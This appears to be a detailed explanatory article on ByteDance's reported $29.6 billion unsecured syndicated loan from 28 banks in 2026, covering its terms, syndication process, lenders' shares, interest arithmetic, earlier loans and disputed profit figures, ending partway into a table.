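# ByteDance's $29.6 billion bank loan for AI investment

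## ByteDance and the terms of the loan

In September 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, agreed to borrow up to $29.6 billion from 28 banks. It is the largest loan ByteDance has raised outside China. Press reports in early September linked it mainly to artificial intelligence projects abroad, when the company was considering more than doubling its spending on data centres and other equipment. ByteDance did not announce the loan, and almost everything public about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to news agencies.

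ByteDance is a private company based in Beijing that became known for its short-video apps, Douyin in China and TikTok in other countries. It also runs Doubao, a chatbot, and Volcano Engine, a cloud business that sells computing power and AI models to other firms. The company publishes no financial statements, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*, and estimates of its value vary widely. 新浪财经's *知情人士：银团同意向字节跳动提供296亿美元贷款用于经营* (2026), a news item on the Chinese portal Sina, described an internal memo that priced employees' stock units at $241.35 each, implying a company value of more than $400 billion. A private share sale earlier in the year had implied more than $600 billion.

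ByteDance has not explained why it wants dollars from abroad when it earns so much at home. The usual reason is probably the right one, that domestic earnings such as Douyin's are in yuan, and China limits how freely companies can convert yuan and send it out of the country. Chips, servers and data-centre space outside China mostly cost dollars. An offshore loan (money that a Chinese company borrows outside mainland China, usually in dollars) gives ByteDance cash abroad to pay for them. TikTok's foreign earnings can also cover some of these costs, but a loan is a fast way to raise a very large sum.

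ByteDance has borrowed before. Osawa's *ByteDance in Talks to Borrow Up to $5 Billion*, an article for the technology news site The Information, described a loan meant to refinance debt and pay for overseas expansion. In 2024 ByteDance raised $10.8 billion from about 20 lenders, and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the money was expected to support the company's overseas operations.

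### What ByteDance agreed with the banks

The deal is a syndicated loan, in which several banks each lend part of the total on common terms. Bankers use the word "facility" for both the agreement and the maximum sum it makes available, so a company can sign a $29.6 billion facility without borrowing any of it. ByteDance's loan is unsecured, meaning the company pledged no assets or shares and the lenders rely on its general ability to repay.

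The loan's interest rate is a variable benchmark, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), plus a fixed margin. SOFR is a US dollar interest rate that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes every business day. "Secured" refers to the overnight loans behind the benchmark, not to ByteDance's loan. ByteDance's opening margin is 68 basis points, or 0.68% (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). If the company drew the whole $29.6 billion, each basis point would cost it about $3 million a year and the full margin about $200 million, on top of the interest at SOFR.

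These are the main terms as the press reported them in September 2026:

| Term | As reported |
| --- | --- |
| Amount | $29.6 billion, up from a planned $20 billion |
| Lenders | 28 banks, some of them acting through branches or subsidiaries |
| Coordinators | Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase |
| Length | Three years, with options to extend to five |
| Opening margin | 68 basis points over SOFR |
| Collateral | None |
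| Stated use | "General corporate purposes" |

The Chinese finance site JRJ, citing Bloomberg in *字节跳动据报获近300亿美元贷款 为亚洲今年第二大* (2026), reported that the loan's initial margin is 68 basis points and that the margin changes if ByteDance extends the loan. JRJ gave no figure for the change. ByteDance has not published the agreement, so it is unclear whether an extension needs the lenders' consent. Repayment is due in 2029, or about September 2031 with the full extension.

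The loan has no collateral, which is property that a lender can seize if the borrower defaults. The Next Web wrote that lenders are treating TikTok and Douyin revenue "as the collateral", but this is a figure of speech, because nobody has pledged that revenue to the banks.

The loosest of the loan's terms is its stated use, "general corporate purposes", which covers nearly anything a company does, from paying salaries to buying chips. When the first reports appeared in June, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying it was unclear how ByteDance would use the funds. By August the stated use was mainly general corporate purposes, and in mid-September 新浪财经 reported that these include investment in AI research and development.

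The loan's link to AI rests on its timing and on what unnamed people have said about the company's plans. No reported term obliges ByteDance to spend the money on AI. On 27 May, four weeks before the loan talks became public, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering up to $70 billion of capital expenditure for the year. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, chips and buildings, and accountants normally count rent separately. ByteDance planned to cover much of that sum from profits, but even if the loan pays for other things, it frees cash for AI. It seems fair to call this a loan for AI in the sense that ByteDance would probably not have sought so much without its AI plans.

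In June, Bloomberg described the loan as "new-money", meaning fresh borrowing that doesn't replace older debt. Part of ByteDance's 2024 loan, by contrast, went toward refinancing $5 billion that the company had borrowed in 2021. The new loan is about 2.7 times as large as the $10.8 billion loan from 2024. But if the 2024 loan replaced the whole $5 billion, it provided only $5.8 billion in additional cash, and the 2026 loan offers about five times that. This comparison assumes that the 2026 loan remained entirely new money as it grew from $20 billion to $29.6 billion, which ByteDance has not confirmed.

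### From first talks to signing

9fin, a service that covers debt markets, was first to report the news, on 23 June, in *ByteDance seeks $20bn new money loan* (Tsui, 2026). Bloomberg's report on the preliminary talks followed on 24 June and already included the three-year term and the possible extension to five years.

ByteDance launched the loan in July at $20 billion, with an option to increase it. The coordinating banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan, invited other banks to join and gave them until 19 August to commit. That day the Chinese technology outlet Bianews, in 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), cited a Bloomberg report that banks had offered more than $30 billion and that ByteDance had not decided whether to borrow more than the original $20 billion. Bloomberg reported the final figure of $29.6 billion on 3 September, and Reuters published its own report on 4 September.

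The loan is often given as "$30 billion", mostly because $29.6 billion is rounded up, which overstates the loan by $400 million, or a little over 1%. The figure also echoes the August reports that banks had offered "more than $30 billion". 鞭牛士 confused those offers with the loan in its headline, which said that ByteDance had obtained a loan of over $30 billion, two weeks before the company's choice became known.

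Many early September headlines also announced prematurely that ByteDance had "landed" or "obtained" the money. A bank's offer is only a promise to lend up to some amount. When the offers add up to more than the borrower wants, the coordinators must settle how much each bank will lend, and each bank must confirm its share before the parties sign. On 3 September the banks were still confirming their shares. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) was more careful than most, describing the company as "preparing to receive" a loan that nobody had formally signed.

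Caixin, a Chinese financial news group, checked the loan's status on 6 September. Its Chinese-language article, 财新网's *字节跳动获得296亿美元贷款* (2026), reports that a person close to ByteDance confirmed the loan and that the banks were still returning signed confirmations of their shares. On the evening of 7 September, the English version, Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026), still described ByteDance as "finalizing" the deal.

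On Monday 14 September, the Hong Kong Commercial Daily (香港商報) reported in *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026) that ByteDance had signed with 28 banks the week before. Together with Caixin's account, this suggests the signing took place between 7 and 11 September, if it fell on a working day. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) carried the same news in *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*.

Both Hong Kong papers were relaying Bloomberg, so they count as one source for the signing. Bloomberg's report is fairly convincing because it included the exact number of banks and the sums several of them had promised, the sort of detail that exists only once the shares are final. It also fits what Caixin had heard a few days earlier. Neither ByteDance nor any of the banks has publicly confirmed the signing, but there is no competing account in which the deal stalled, so it is reasonable to treat the loan as signed.

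On 16 September, Sina Finance (新浪财经) repeated that the banks had agreed to the loan earlier that month, but it did not report that ByteDance had drawn any of the money or that the terms had changed. How much of the $29.6 billion ByteDance has drawn is unknown, and because the company publishes no accounts, it could draw the full amount without any public record.

### How far to trust the figures

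Most articles about the loan repeat Bloomberg, sometimes through another outlet, so their number overstates how much evidence there is. TechNode, for example, summarised a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That report, *字节跳动将获得约296亿美元银团贷款* (第一财经, 2026), says that Yicai had "learned" of the loan but does not indicate from whom, and its details match Bloomberg's so closely that it is hard to count as independent. Caixin's confirmation is stronger evidence because its reporter spoke to a person close to the borrower, although outsiders cannot tell whether that person had also talked to Bloomberg.

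In August a ByteDance spokesperson did not comment, and Citigroup and JPMorgan declined to comment, according to 鞭牛士. ByteDance had not responded to 第一财经 when the outlet published its report on 3 September.

Still, some of the figures are more reliable than others. Coordinators have to give the amount, length and margin to every bank they invite, so many bankers and lawyers must have seen them, and a wrong number would probably have drawn a correction. The unnamed people also have a decent record on this deal. The three-year length and the option to extend to five years were reported in June and unchanged in the reports of the signing, and the launch size matched the June figure. Totals reported before a signing are less reliable. Feng put the planned 2024 loan at $9.5 billion, but the final loan was $10.8 billion.

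Claims about what ByteDance intends to do are weaker evidence. A banker in the syndicate knows what the company told its lenders, which may have been little more than "general corporate purposes". The $70 billion spending figure is one such claim, and The Next Web points out that sources differ on whether ByteDance has decided to spend that much or is only considering it.

ByteDance has not disclosed the fees it is paying the banks, any financial tests it must keep meeting, or the events that would let the lenders demand early repayment. Such tests and repayment clauses matter because they provide most of the banks' protection on an unsecured loan.

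## How the banks were recruited and the price was set

Banks limit how much they lend to any one customer, so ByteDance almost certainly needed a group of banks, called a syndicate, to borrow $20 billion. To form one, the borrower appoints coordinators, who sound out a few banks, send terms to a larger group with a deadline for replies, and then divide the loan among the banks that accept. This took ByteDance about eleven weeks, counting from the first press report of the talks on 23 June to the signing in September.

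### From soundings to signed shares

Syndications usually start with soundings, which are private talks with banks that could lend large amounts. ByteDance's were still at an early stage on 24 June, when *ByteDance seeking US$20 bil in its largest-ever offshore loan*, by Lee, Li and Lindberg for Bloomberg, reported that the details could change. Soundings let a borrower learn at little risk whether its size and price are realistic, because hardly anyone notices if it then asks for less. ByteDance lost that advantage because the press had the story almost at once. Soundings also give the banks' credit departments time to study the borrower's finances. The Next Web pointed out that the lenders have seen ByteDance's books, while most of its regulators have not.

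No report describes Citigroup and JPMorgan as having underwritten the loan when they launched it in July. Underwriting would have meant promising to lend the whole sum themselves if other banks stayed away. The option to go above the initial $20 billion fits better with a deal in which the borrower sets the size after seeing what the banks offer.

The invitation had three levels of commitment, Bianews reported in August, citing Bloomberg. A bank that offered at least $1 billion could call itself a "mandated lead arranger and bookrunner", and one that offered at least $500 million could call itself a "mandated lead arranger". Banks could also join with less than $500 million. Most banks with such titles do very little arranging, but they value the titles because industry rankings count the deals a bank has led. A larger commitment also normally earns a higher upfront fee. The levels therefore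 encourage banks to offer more than they otherwise would.

By the 19 August deadline, orders had passed $30 billion, at least one and a half times the launch amount of $20 billion. Order totals can exaggerate demand, because a bank that expects the coordinators to cut back every offer may ask for more than it wants. If ByteDance had kept to $20 billion, the banks would have received on average no more than two-thirds of their orders.

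ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion. If the banks' offers totaled only a little more than $30 billion, it accepted nearly all of them, and any bank that had offered more than it wanted to lend had to lend the extra too. The shares reported in the press also suggest that ByteDance did not cut every offer by the same proportion. They are round numbers such as $3 billion and $1.5 billion, and a uniform cut would probably have left less even figures, though journalists may have rounded them. The total of $29.6 billion is also an odd target for a company to set, and looks more like the sum of the offers ByteDance accepted.

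A borrower with too many orders can also lower the margin and see which banks stay. The September reports gave a margin of 68 basis points but did not indicate whether ByteDance had offered that rate in July or cut it after the orders came in. At the least, the company didn't have to raise the margin to get nearly 50% more than it had asked for.

The coordinators then told each bank its share, and the banks confirmed and signed. In a syndicated loan, each bank normally owes the borrower only its own share, so if one of the 28 failed to pay when ByteDance drew the money, the other 27 would not have to make up the difference.

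### Who lent the money

Early September reports said the lenders were Chinese, US, European and Singaporean banks, with the Chinese banks providing over 60% of the money. The Hong Kong Commercial Daily reported in its coverage of the signing that 15 Chinese banks lent about $18.9 billion, or 64%. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) lent $3 billion, Bank of China $2.5 billion and China Construction Bank $1.5 billion. HSBC and two other foreign banks lent $1.5 billion each, the most of any lender from outside China.

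The rest follows by subtraction. In this table the amounts for the two groups of "other" banks, and all the averages, are calculated from the reported figures:

| Lenders | Amount | Share of loan | Average per bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICBC, Bank of China and China Construction Bank | $7.0 billion | 24% | $2.3 billion |
| 12 other Chinese banks | $11.9 billion | 40% | $990 million |
| HSBC and two other foreign banks | $4.5 billion | 15% | $1.5 billion |
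| 10 other foreign banks | $6.2 billion | 21% | $620 million |
| All 28 banks | $29.6 billion | 100% | $1.06 billion |

The average of $1.06 billion is above the minimum for the top level of commitment, but a few very large lenders raise it. The 22 banks outside the top six lent an average of about $820 million each, which would put a typical one in the middle level.

The 13 foreign banks together lent about $10.7 billion. ByteDance's entire 2024 loan was almost exactly that size and included money from Chinese banks, so foreign banks have almost certainly lent more this time. But they lent only about half of what ByteDance wanted at launch. They might have offered more if the Chinese banks had offered less, but on these numbers ByteDance needed the Chinese banks to reach even $20 billion.

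The three largest Chinese lenders are state-controlled, so the government may have encouraged them to support a national technology champion, though there is no reporting that it did. Political favour is unlikely to have pushed the price well below the market rate, because 13 foreign banks, which had no such reason to join, lent more than $10 billion at the same margin.

It is harder to say how the Chinese banks obtained $18.9 billion in US dollars. ICBC has assets worth several trillion dollars, so $3 billion is a very small part of its business, but most of those assets are in yuan. A Chinese bank can get dollars from customers' deposits, such as those of exporters, or it can borrow them from other banks, sell dollar bonds, or swap yuan for dollars for a fixed period. A bank with cheap dollar deposits and few places to lend them could make a decent profit at 68 basis points over SOFR, while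 one that had to borrow the dollars at market rates would make much less.

There is little evidence on which source the 15 banks used. Some of the 28 lenders took part through branches and subsidiaries. These may be offices in places such as Hong Kong, where Chinese banks do much of their dollar business, but they could just as well belong to the foreign banks. A surplus of dollars at Chinese banks would explain their large share of this loan, but that explanation is still a guess.

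### Why demand was strong in a weak market

ByteDance raised the loan in a weak year for Asian lending. Lee and colleagues reported that loans in dollars, euros and yen to borrowers in Asia-Pacific outside Japan totaled $61 billion by late June, down 20% from a year earlier and the lowest in 16 years. Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* (2026), also relying on Bloomberg, called it the weakest first half in 16 years. ByteDance's loan equals almost half of that total.

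If lending falls because banks are short of money or nervous, margins should rise, but if it falls because companies don't want to borrow, banks should compete for good customers and margins should fall. ByteDance's margin fell from 85 basis points in 2024 to 68, on a loan nearly three times as large, which suggests that banks had money to spare, at least for this borrower.

The situation was similar when ByteDance launched its 2024 loan. TechNode Global, relaying Bloomberg, described the Asian loan market then as "flush with liquidity amid dismal deal flow". One likely reason for the shortage of deals is that many Chinese companies can borrow yuan at home more cheaply than dollars. The cheaper yuan are less useful to companies that need dollars outside China, as ByteDance does.

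Not all the evidence from 2026 suggests that banks had too much money to lend. Half a dozen bankers said in a Bloomberg article, carried by The Edge Singapore, that less money was coming from the Middle East, where banks had become choosier about foreign loans in order to keep funds for their home markets. Ashish Sharma, HSBC's head of loan syndication for Asia-Pacific, expected those flows to recover over time. The reduced supply should have made it harder for ByteDance to raise its loan.

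But Asian lending to the Middle East shrank too. Asian banks had lent heavily to borrowers there for a couple of years, but the war in the region made them hesitate in March 2026, as IFR's *APAC lenders hit pause on Middle Eastern loans* (2026) reported. Japanese banks, which had plenty of cheap money, were reconsidering their approach, and some international lenders in Hong Kong had paused talks on new deals. This left money for other borrowers, though it is doubtful that much of it reached ByteDance. The Japanese banks wanted higher margins than they could get at home, 68 basis points is not high, and none of the lenders named in the press is Japanese.

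Lending also fell worldwide. ION Analytics' *Global issuance falls 22% QoQ and 12% YoY amid tech selloff* put loans across the Americas, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific at $1.37 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, 12% less than a year earlier. It attributed the fall partly to the war in Iran and fears about oil prices, and noted that 2025 had been a record year. Asia's drop was steeper, at 20%, although the two figures cover different periods and currencies. The comparison suggests that some of Asia's weakness came from a general unwillingness to start new projects and had little to do with the health of Asian banks.

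The spare-money explanation seems the better one, but it is only partial. Banks with spare money still turn down weak borrowers, and banks can compete to lend to a few companies even when cash is short for most. Margins on other large Asian loans from the same months would help to show whether the market or ByteDance itself caused the fall in ByteDance's margin. If those margins fell too, the cause was probably the market.

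posttoday's *ByteDance ปิดดีลเงินกู้เฉียด 3 หมื่นล้านดอลลาร์ ขยาย Data Center* (2026), an article in a Thai business publication, read the deal as a sign that Asia's loan market was reviving. That seems premature. A single loan of this size will make the annual total look much better without a single additional company having decided to borrow.

### What the banks hope to earn

The margin earns a bank very little for each dollar it lends. HSBC would earn about $10 million a year over SOFR on its $1.5 billion, and ICBC about $20 million on its $3 billion. Each bank has to use that income to cover any funding costs above SOFR, the cost of the capital it must hold against the loan, and the risk that ByteDance does not repay.

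Bankers have long said openly that they accept this because a loan helps them win other work. Zhong and Tse (2019), in *‘You Can’t Not Be There’*, interviewed several bankers soon after ByteDance's first syndicated loan. Benjamin Ng, who ran Asia-Pacific debt syndication at Citigroup, said that the returns were "usually acceptable" given the borrowers' low debts and the chance to sell those companies other services later. The most valuable of these services was managing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Morgan Stanley earned $41 million from Uber's IPO, about a year after it helped arrange a $1.1 billion loan for the company.

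Banks were then charging 2% to 3% of the value of the shares sold in a Hong Kong IPO. At 2%, a $10 billion share sale by ByteDance would earn its banks $200 million, about a year's margin on the whole $29.6 billion loan. Vey-Sern Ling, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Zhong and Tse that a bank that stays out of the loan risks losing its place in such a sale to a rival.

Seven years later ByteDance has not held an IPO, and Lee and colleagues saw few signs that it was in a hurry to do so. The hope of an IPO therefore cannot be the whole reason banks keep lending. A company of ByteDance's size also needs currency exchange, deposits and trade finance, and it may one day sell bonds. The prospect of such business helps explain why the margin is so thin. The banks are pricing their whole relationship with ByteDance, and may not earn much from the loan itself.

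### Calculating the interest

The interest for any period comes from a simple formula:

interest = principal × (SOFR + margin) × days ÷ 360

The principal is the amount ByteDance has drawn, and the days are the actual number in the period. Dollar lenders have long divided by 360 instead of 365, which makes the annual cost about 1.4% higher than the quoted rate implies.

SOFR changes from day to day, so a round figure of 4% will serve for illustration. The total rate is then 4.68%. If ByteDance had drawn the full $29.6 billion, a 90-day period would cost it:

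$29.6 billion × 4.68% × 90 ÷ 360 = $346 million

Of this, $296 million comes from SOFR and $50 million from the margin. Interest over a 365-day year would be about $1.40 billion. It would be about $1.10 billion if SOFR were 3% and about $1.70 billion if SOFR were 5%.

The margin is the part of the interest rate that ByteDance could negotiate. On the full loan, 68 basis points come to about $201 million a year, compared with about $252 million at the 2024 margin of 85 basis points. Counting 365 days instead of 360 adds roughly $3 million to each figure. The lower margin saves ByteDance about $50 million a year, or $150 million over three years.

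That saving is useful, but a rise in SOFR of 17 basis points would cancel it. The Federal Reserve usually moves its interest rates by at least 25 basis points at a time. US monetary policy therefore affects ByteDance's interest bill more than anything its bankers could have negotiated. The company can protect itself by swapping the variable rate for a fixed one, but it has not disclosed whether it has done so.

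These sums could change slightly depending on how the loan applies SOFR. Lenders can, for example, compound the daily rates over the period or use a forward-looking rate fixed at the start. The press has not reported which method this loan uses.

### ByteDance's loans since 2019

ByteDance has borrowed from bank syndicates at least four times. The last column of this table is calculated and assumes that the company drew each loan in full:

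| Year | Amount | Lenders | Margin | Margin cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | $1.335 billion | At least 12 | 280 basis points over Libor | $37 million |
| 2021 | $5 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $10.8 billion | About 20 | 85 basis points over SOFR | $92 million |
| 2026 | $29.6 billion | 28 | 68 basis points over SOFR | $201 million |

ByteDance first borrowed in this market in April 2019. The Star's *TikTok owner gets a US$1.3bil loan from Wall Street*, a Bloomberg story, described a group of lenders dominated by Wall Street banks. Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs led the group alongside Bank of China and CMB Wing Lung Bank. Four of the 12 lenders named in the story were Chinese banks or their subsidiaries. By 2026 Chinese banks made up more than half of the lenders and supplied nearly two-thirds of the money.

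ByteDance paid a margin of 280 basis points on that first loan, nearly twice the average of 145 that Zhong and Tse gave for five-year syndicated loans to Chinese borrowers that year. Beike, an online property broker also new to the market, was offering 210. ByteDance was a seven-year-old app developer, and Asian banks were more used to lending to older companies with factories and buildings.

Much less is public about the $5 billion loan of 2021. Bloomberg later reported that it had two parts but did not give the margin. Osawa reported that ByteDance was seeking up to $5 billion and planned to use more than half of it to refinance existing debt. If those talks led to the 2021 loan, ByteDance already owed at least about $2.5 billion, so it must have had debts beyond the $1.335 billion it borrowed in 2019. If the talks came later, the debt to be refinanced may have been the 2021 loan.

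In 2024 ByteDance returned to the loan market to borrow $9.5 billion. The Star's *ByteDance taps banks for $9.5 billion Asia dollar corporate loan, sources say* carried a Reuters story that cited two sources of its own and matched Bloomberg's on the amount, the length and the three coordinators, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Banks again offered more than ByteDance had asked for, and the loan grew by 14% to $10.8 billion. The Edge Singapore's *ByteDance to sign US$10.8 bil corporate loan in Asian record* noted that ByteDance was facing calls in the US to sell TikTok at the time.

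The 2026 loan's structure closely resembles that of the 2024 loan. Both run for three years with a possible extension to five, and Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated both, with Goldman Sachs joining them only in 2024. The main difference is the average amount each bank lent, which nearly doubled from about $540 million to $1.06 billion, while the number of lenders rose by about 40%. The 2024 loan does not fall due until 2027 at the earliest, so unless ByteDance repays it early, banks that joined both loans may be owed money on both, and ByteDance's combined debt could reach $40.4 billion.

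### How far the prices are comparable

ByteDance's borrowing cost fell, but the size of the fall can't be measured by the drop in margin from 280 basis points to 68, because the two margins are added to different benchmark rates.

Libor, the London interbank offered rate, was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from each other without collateral, typically for one, three or six months. It therefore included some compensation for the risk that a bank might fail and for tying up money for that long. SOFR is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, so it includes almost no compensation for either. Libor was usually higher, so a loan at 280 basis points over Libor generally cost more than one at 280 over SOFR.

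When lenders moved old contracts from Libor to SOFR, they needed a standard way to make up the difference. The derivatives industry settled on the median gap between the two rates over the five years to March 2021, which was about 26 basis points for three-month Libor. Adding this to ByteDance's 2019 margin gives roughly 306 basis points over SOFR. On that basis, the margin has fallen by about 238 basis points since 2019, compared with 212 without the adjustment. This is approximate, because the gap varied from day to day and the loan may not have used the three-month rate.

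The comparison between 2024 and 2026 does not have this problem, because both margins are over SOFR and both loans have the same length, but it leaves out fees. Banks in a syndicate normally receive an upfront fee, a percentage of what each one lends, and the coordinators usually get more for their work. Bankers spread the fee over the life of the loan and add it to the margin to get an "all-in" rate. For example, a 0.3% fee on a three-year loan is worth 10 basis points a year, and would turn a margin of 68 basis points into an all-in rate of 78.

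ByteDance has not disclosed the fees on either loan. If the upfront fee were 51 basis points higher in 2026 than in 2024, the difference would cost ByteDance about $151 million and cancel out three years of savings from the lower margin. A difference that big seems unlikely because banks offered more money than the company asked for, but a smaller one in either direction is quite possible. ByteDance may also owe a fee on any money it has arranged to borrow but not yet drawn. It is probably paying less than in 2024, as is often claimed, but the reported figures show only that the margin is lower.

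## Why banks lent without collateral

The banks accepted a margin of 68 basis points with no collateral to seize if ByteDance stops paying. A source told Reuters in September that they were relying "purely on ByteDance's name", meaning its credit standing. Banks commonly lend on this basis to large companies with steady profits. "Purely" is a slight exaggeration, since the banks have seen accounts that the public hasn't. To be repaid, they need ByteDance to stay solvent until at least 2029.

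### What an unsecured lender can claim

If ByteDance missed a payment, the lenders could normally demand the whole loan back at once and sue for it. If the company were insolvent, meaning unable to pay its debts, a liquidator would sell what it owned and divide the money among the banks, suppliers, landlords and other unsecured creditors in proportion to their claims. Shareholders would get nothing until the creditors had their money back.

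A lender with collateral has first claim on particular assets. Suppose a company owes $30 billion to one group of banks and $10 billion to another, and its chips sell for $8 billion and everything else for $12 billion. Without collateral, the banks share $20 billion to cover $40 billion of debt, so each gets back 50 cents on the dollar. If the smaller group holds a pledge over the chips, it takes the $8 billion and claims the $2 billion it is still owed from the other assets. The remaining $12 billion then has to cover $32 billion of debt, so the larger group gets back 37.5 cents on the dollar, or $11.25 billion instead of $15 billion.

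Banks that lend without collateral can be left worse off if the borrower later gives collateral to other lenders. They usually protect themselves with a "negative pledge", the borrower's promise not to give other lenders collateral beyond agreed limits. ByteDance has not disclosed whether its loan includes one, but 28 banks probably would not have lent this much without it.

Collateral might not have been worth much to these lenders. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and a bank that seized thousands of them would have to find a buyer allowed to own them under US export rules. Buildings hold their value longer, but a company can't pledge data centres it rents. ByteDance's yearly profit is also larger than the loan, which makes it a better source of repayment than a rushed sale of equipment.

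The margin gives a rough idea of how small the banks think the risk is. According to 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, the loan's interest rate is among the lowest on comparable loans to Chinese technology companies. If a bank wants the margin to cover its expected losses, the highest yearly chance of default it can accept is:

margin ÷ (1 − share of the loan recovered after a default)

Credit analysts often assume that unsecured lenders recover about 40% of what they are owed after a default. On that assumption, the loan's 0.68% margin would cover expected losses if the chance of default were about 1.1% a year (0.68% ÷ 0.6). The margin also has to cover the banks' capital and costs, so they probably put the chance of default well below 1.1%, unless they are counting on fees and other business to make up the difference.

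### What ByteDance earns

ByteDance made roughly $50 billion of profit in 2025, according to people who told Bloomberg about its spending plans in May. Its net profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, a single-digit percentage less than a year earlier, while revenue rose by around 30%, according to three people with knowledge of the results cited in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

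*字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, 董's longer summary of that report, puts ByteDance's first-half revenue at about $120 billion, slightly more than Meta's $117 billion. It gives 2025 revenue as about $200 billion, up 29%, and net profit as $42 billion, up 27%. Several other outlets published the same numbers in September, but all were repeating The Information.

Bloomberg's 2025 profit figure of $50 billion is $8 billion higher than The Information's. Bloomberg wrote only "profit", so its sources may have meant profit before tax. The difference is 16% of Bloomberg's figure, a believable tax rate for a Chinese technology company, but this explanation is a guess, and both numbers are rounded. The difference matters little for judging the loan.

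More importantly, ByteDance's net margin, the share of revenue left as net profit, has been falling. It went from 26% in 2023 to 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). The full-year figures for 2025 also work out at 21%, but the margin seems to have fallen during that year. Working backwards from the growth rates, ByteDance made a net profit of about $21 billion in each half of 2025, on revenue of about $92 billion in the first half and $108 billion in the second. Its margin would therefore have fallen from about 23% to 19%.

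Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $28 billion higher than a year earlier, but costs, including tax, rose by about $29 billion, or 40%. The Information's sources attributed the fall in profit to AI spending. That is less worrying for a lender than a fall caused by customers leaving, because ByteDance could slow its spending if it ran short of cash. But the servers it has already bought will keep reducing profit for years through depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads their cost over their useful life.

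### The dispute over 2025 profit

A very different figure for 2025 had appeared in April. In the Yicai article *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, Lv (2026) cited one source as saying that net profit had fallen by more than 70% because ByteDance spent heavily on computing power and research in the second half of the year. Lv estimated the 2025 profit at about $9 billion, based on a 2024 profit of $33 billion. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) described the results as "disclosed" by ByteDance, but Lv wrote that the company had not officially confirmed them.

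Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, replied in a public post. According to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, he said the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules used in much of the world, and reflected changes in preferred stock and option costs as well as new investment. Without the preferred stock and option items, he said, revenue and profit had both grown. He conceded that the operating margin fell in the second half of 2025, as Douyin's e-commerce business grew more slowly and new businesses cost more, but said it fell by less than the press had reported. He does not deny in any of the published accounts that net profit under IFRS fell by more than 70%.

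Preferred shares can produce very large losses on paper. Investors in private companies often hold these shares, which they can convert into ordinary shares and sometimes return for their money back. Under IFRS, the company may have to treat the shares as a debt and revalue that debt as the company's value changes. Suppose investors pay $5 billion for preferred shares equal to a tenth of a company worth $50 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, their shares are worth $30 billion, and the company records a $25 billion loss even though it has paid out no cash.

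ByteDance also had a large net loss in 2021, $84.9 billion on revenue of $61.7 billion, according to an internal report described in Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*. Changes in the market value of convertible securities accounted for $75.6 billion of that loss. The operating loss, which excludes those changes, was a little over $7 billion, as PYMNTS noted from the same report. Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* cited an analysis by the Chinese outlet LatePost that also found most of the loss existed only on paper.

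Removing these items is common in the industry, so Li isn't asking for special treatment of ByteDance. Kuaishou, a short-video rival listed in Hong Kong, also presents an adjusted result. Its *Annual Report 2021* adds back the cost of paying staff in shares and changes in the value of its preferred shares and investments.

The $9 billion estimate is probably wrong even if the 70% fall is right. The Information put 2025 profit at $42 billion, up 27%, which implies a 2024 profit of $33 billion, the figure Lv started from. These figures appear to exclude the preferred-share changes, since they show profit rising in 2025. If so, Lv applied the 70% fall to a starting figure from a different measure of profit, and the IFRS profit for 2025 remains unknown.

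Li has an interest in making the company look healthy, but the figures from The Information's three sources, published five months later, match his account of growth and imply the same decline in profit margin in the second half of the year. The banks also offered more than $30 billion at a lower interest margin than in 2024, which would be unlikely if they had seen the underlying business lose most of its profit. The best reading is that profit under IFRS fell by more than 70% while profit from running the business rose by about a quarter.

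### Which profit matters to a lender

ByteDance will repay its loan in cash, so a revaluation of preferred shares matters little to the banks unless investors can demand cash for those shares before the loan falls due. In that case, the money would leave the company before the banks were repaid. ByteDance has not published its shareholders' rights, but lenders would normally check them.

Option costs are harder to dismiss. Paying staff in shares uses no cash at the time, but ByteDance has regularly spent cash buying shares back from employees. A careful lender would subtract that spending from the adjusted profit.

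Adjusted profit also leaves out most of what a company spends on new equipment in the year it buys it. Free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure, is the measure most relevant to a lender. ByteDance doesn't publish it, but its profit in 2026 is reportedly running at about $40 billion a year, and it has considered capital expenditure of up to $70 billion. Ignoring smaller items, depreciation would have to reach $30 billion for cash coming in to match cash going out. That looks too high for a company whose capital expenditure was under $35 billion the year before. If ByteDance spends the full $70 billion this year, it will probably have to cover part of it from savings or loans.

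### Setting the debt against profit

With SOFR at 4%, as in the earlier illustration, a year's interest on the full loan is about $1.40 billion. Repaying the loan with the last year's interest would take $31.0 billion. The table shows both sums as a share of one year's profit, and then as a share of half that profit:

| Yearly profit | Interest | Interest if profit halves | Repayment | Repayment if profit halves |
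| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
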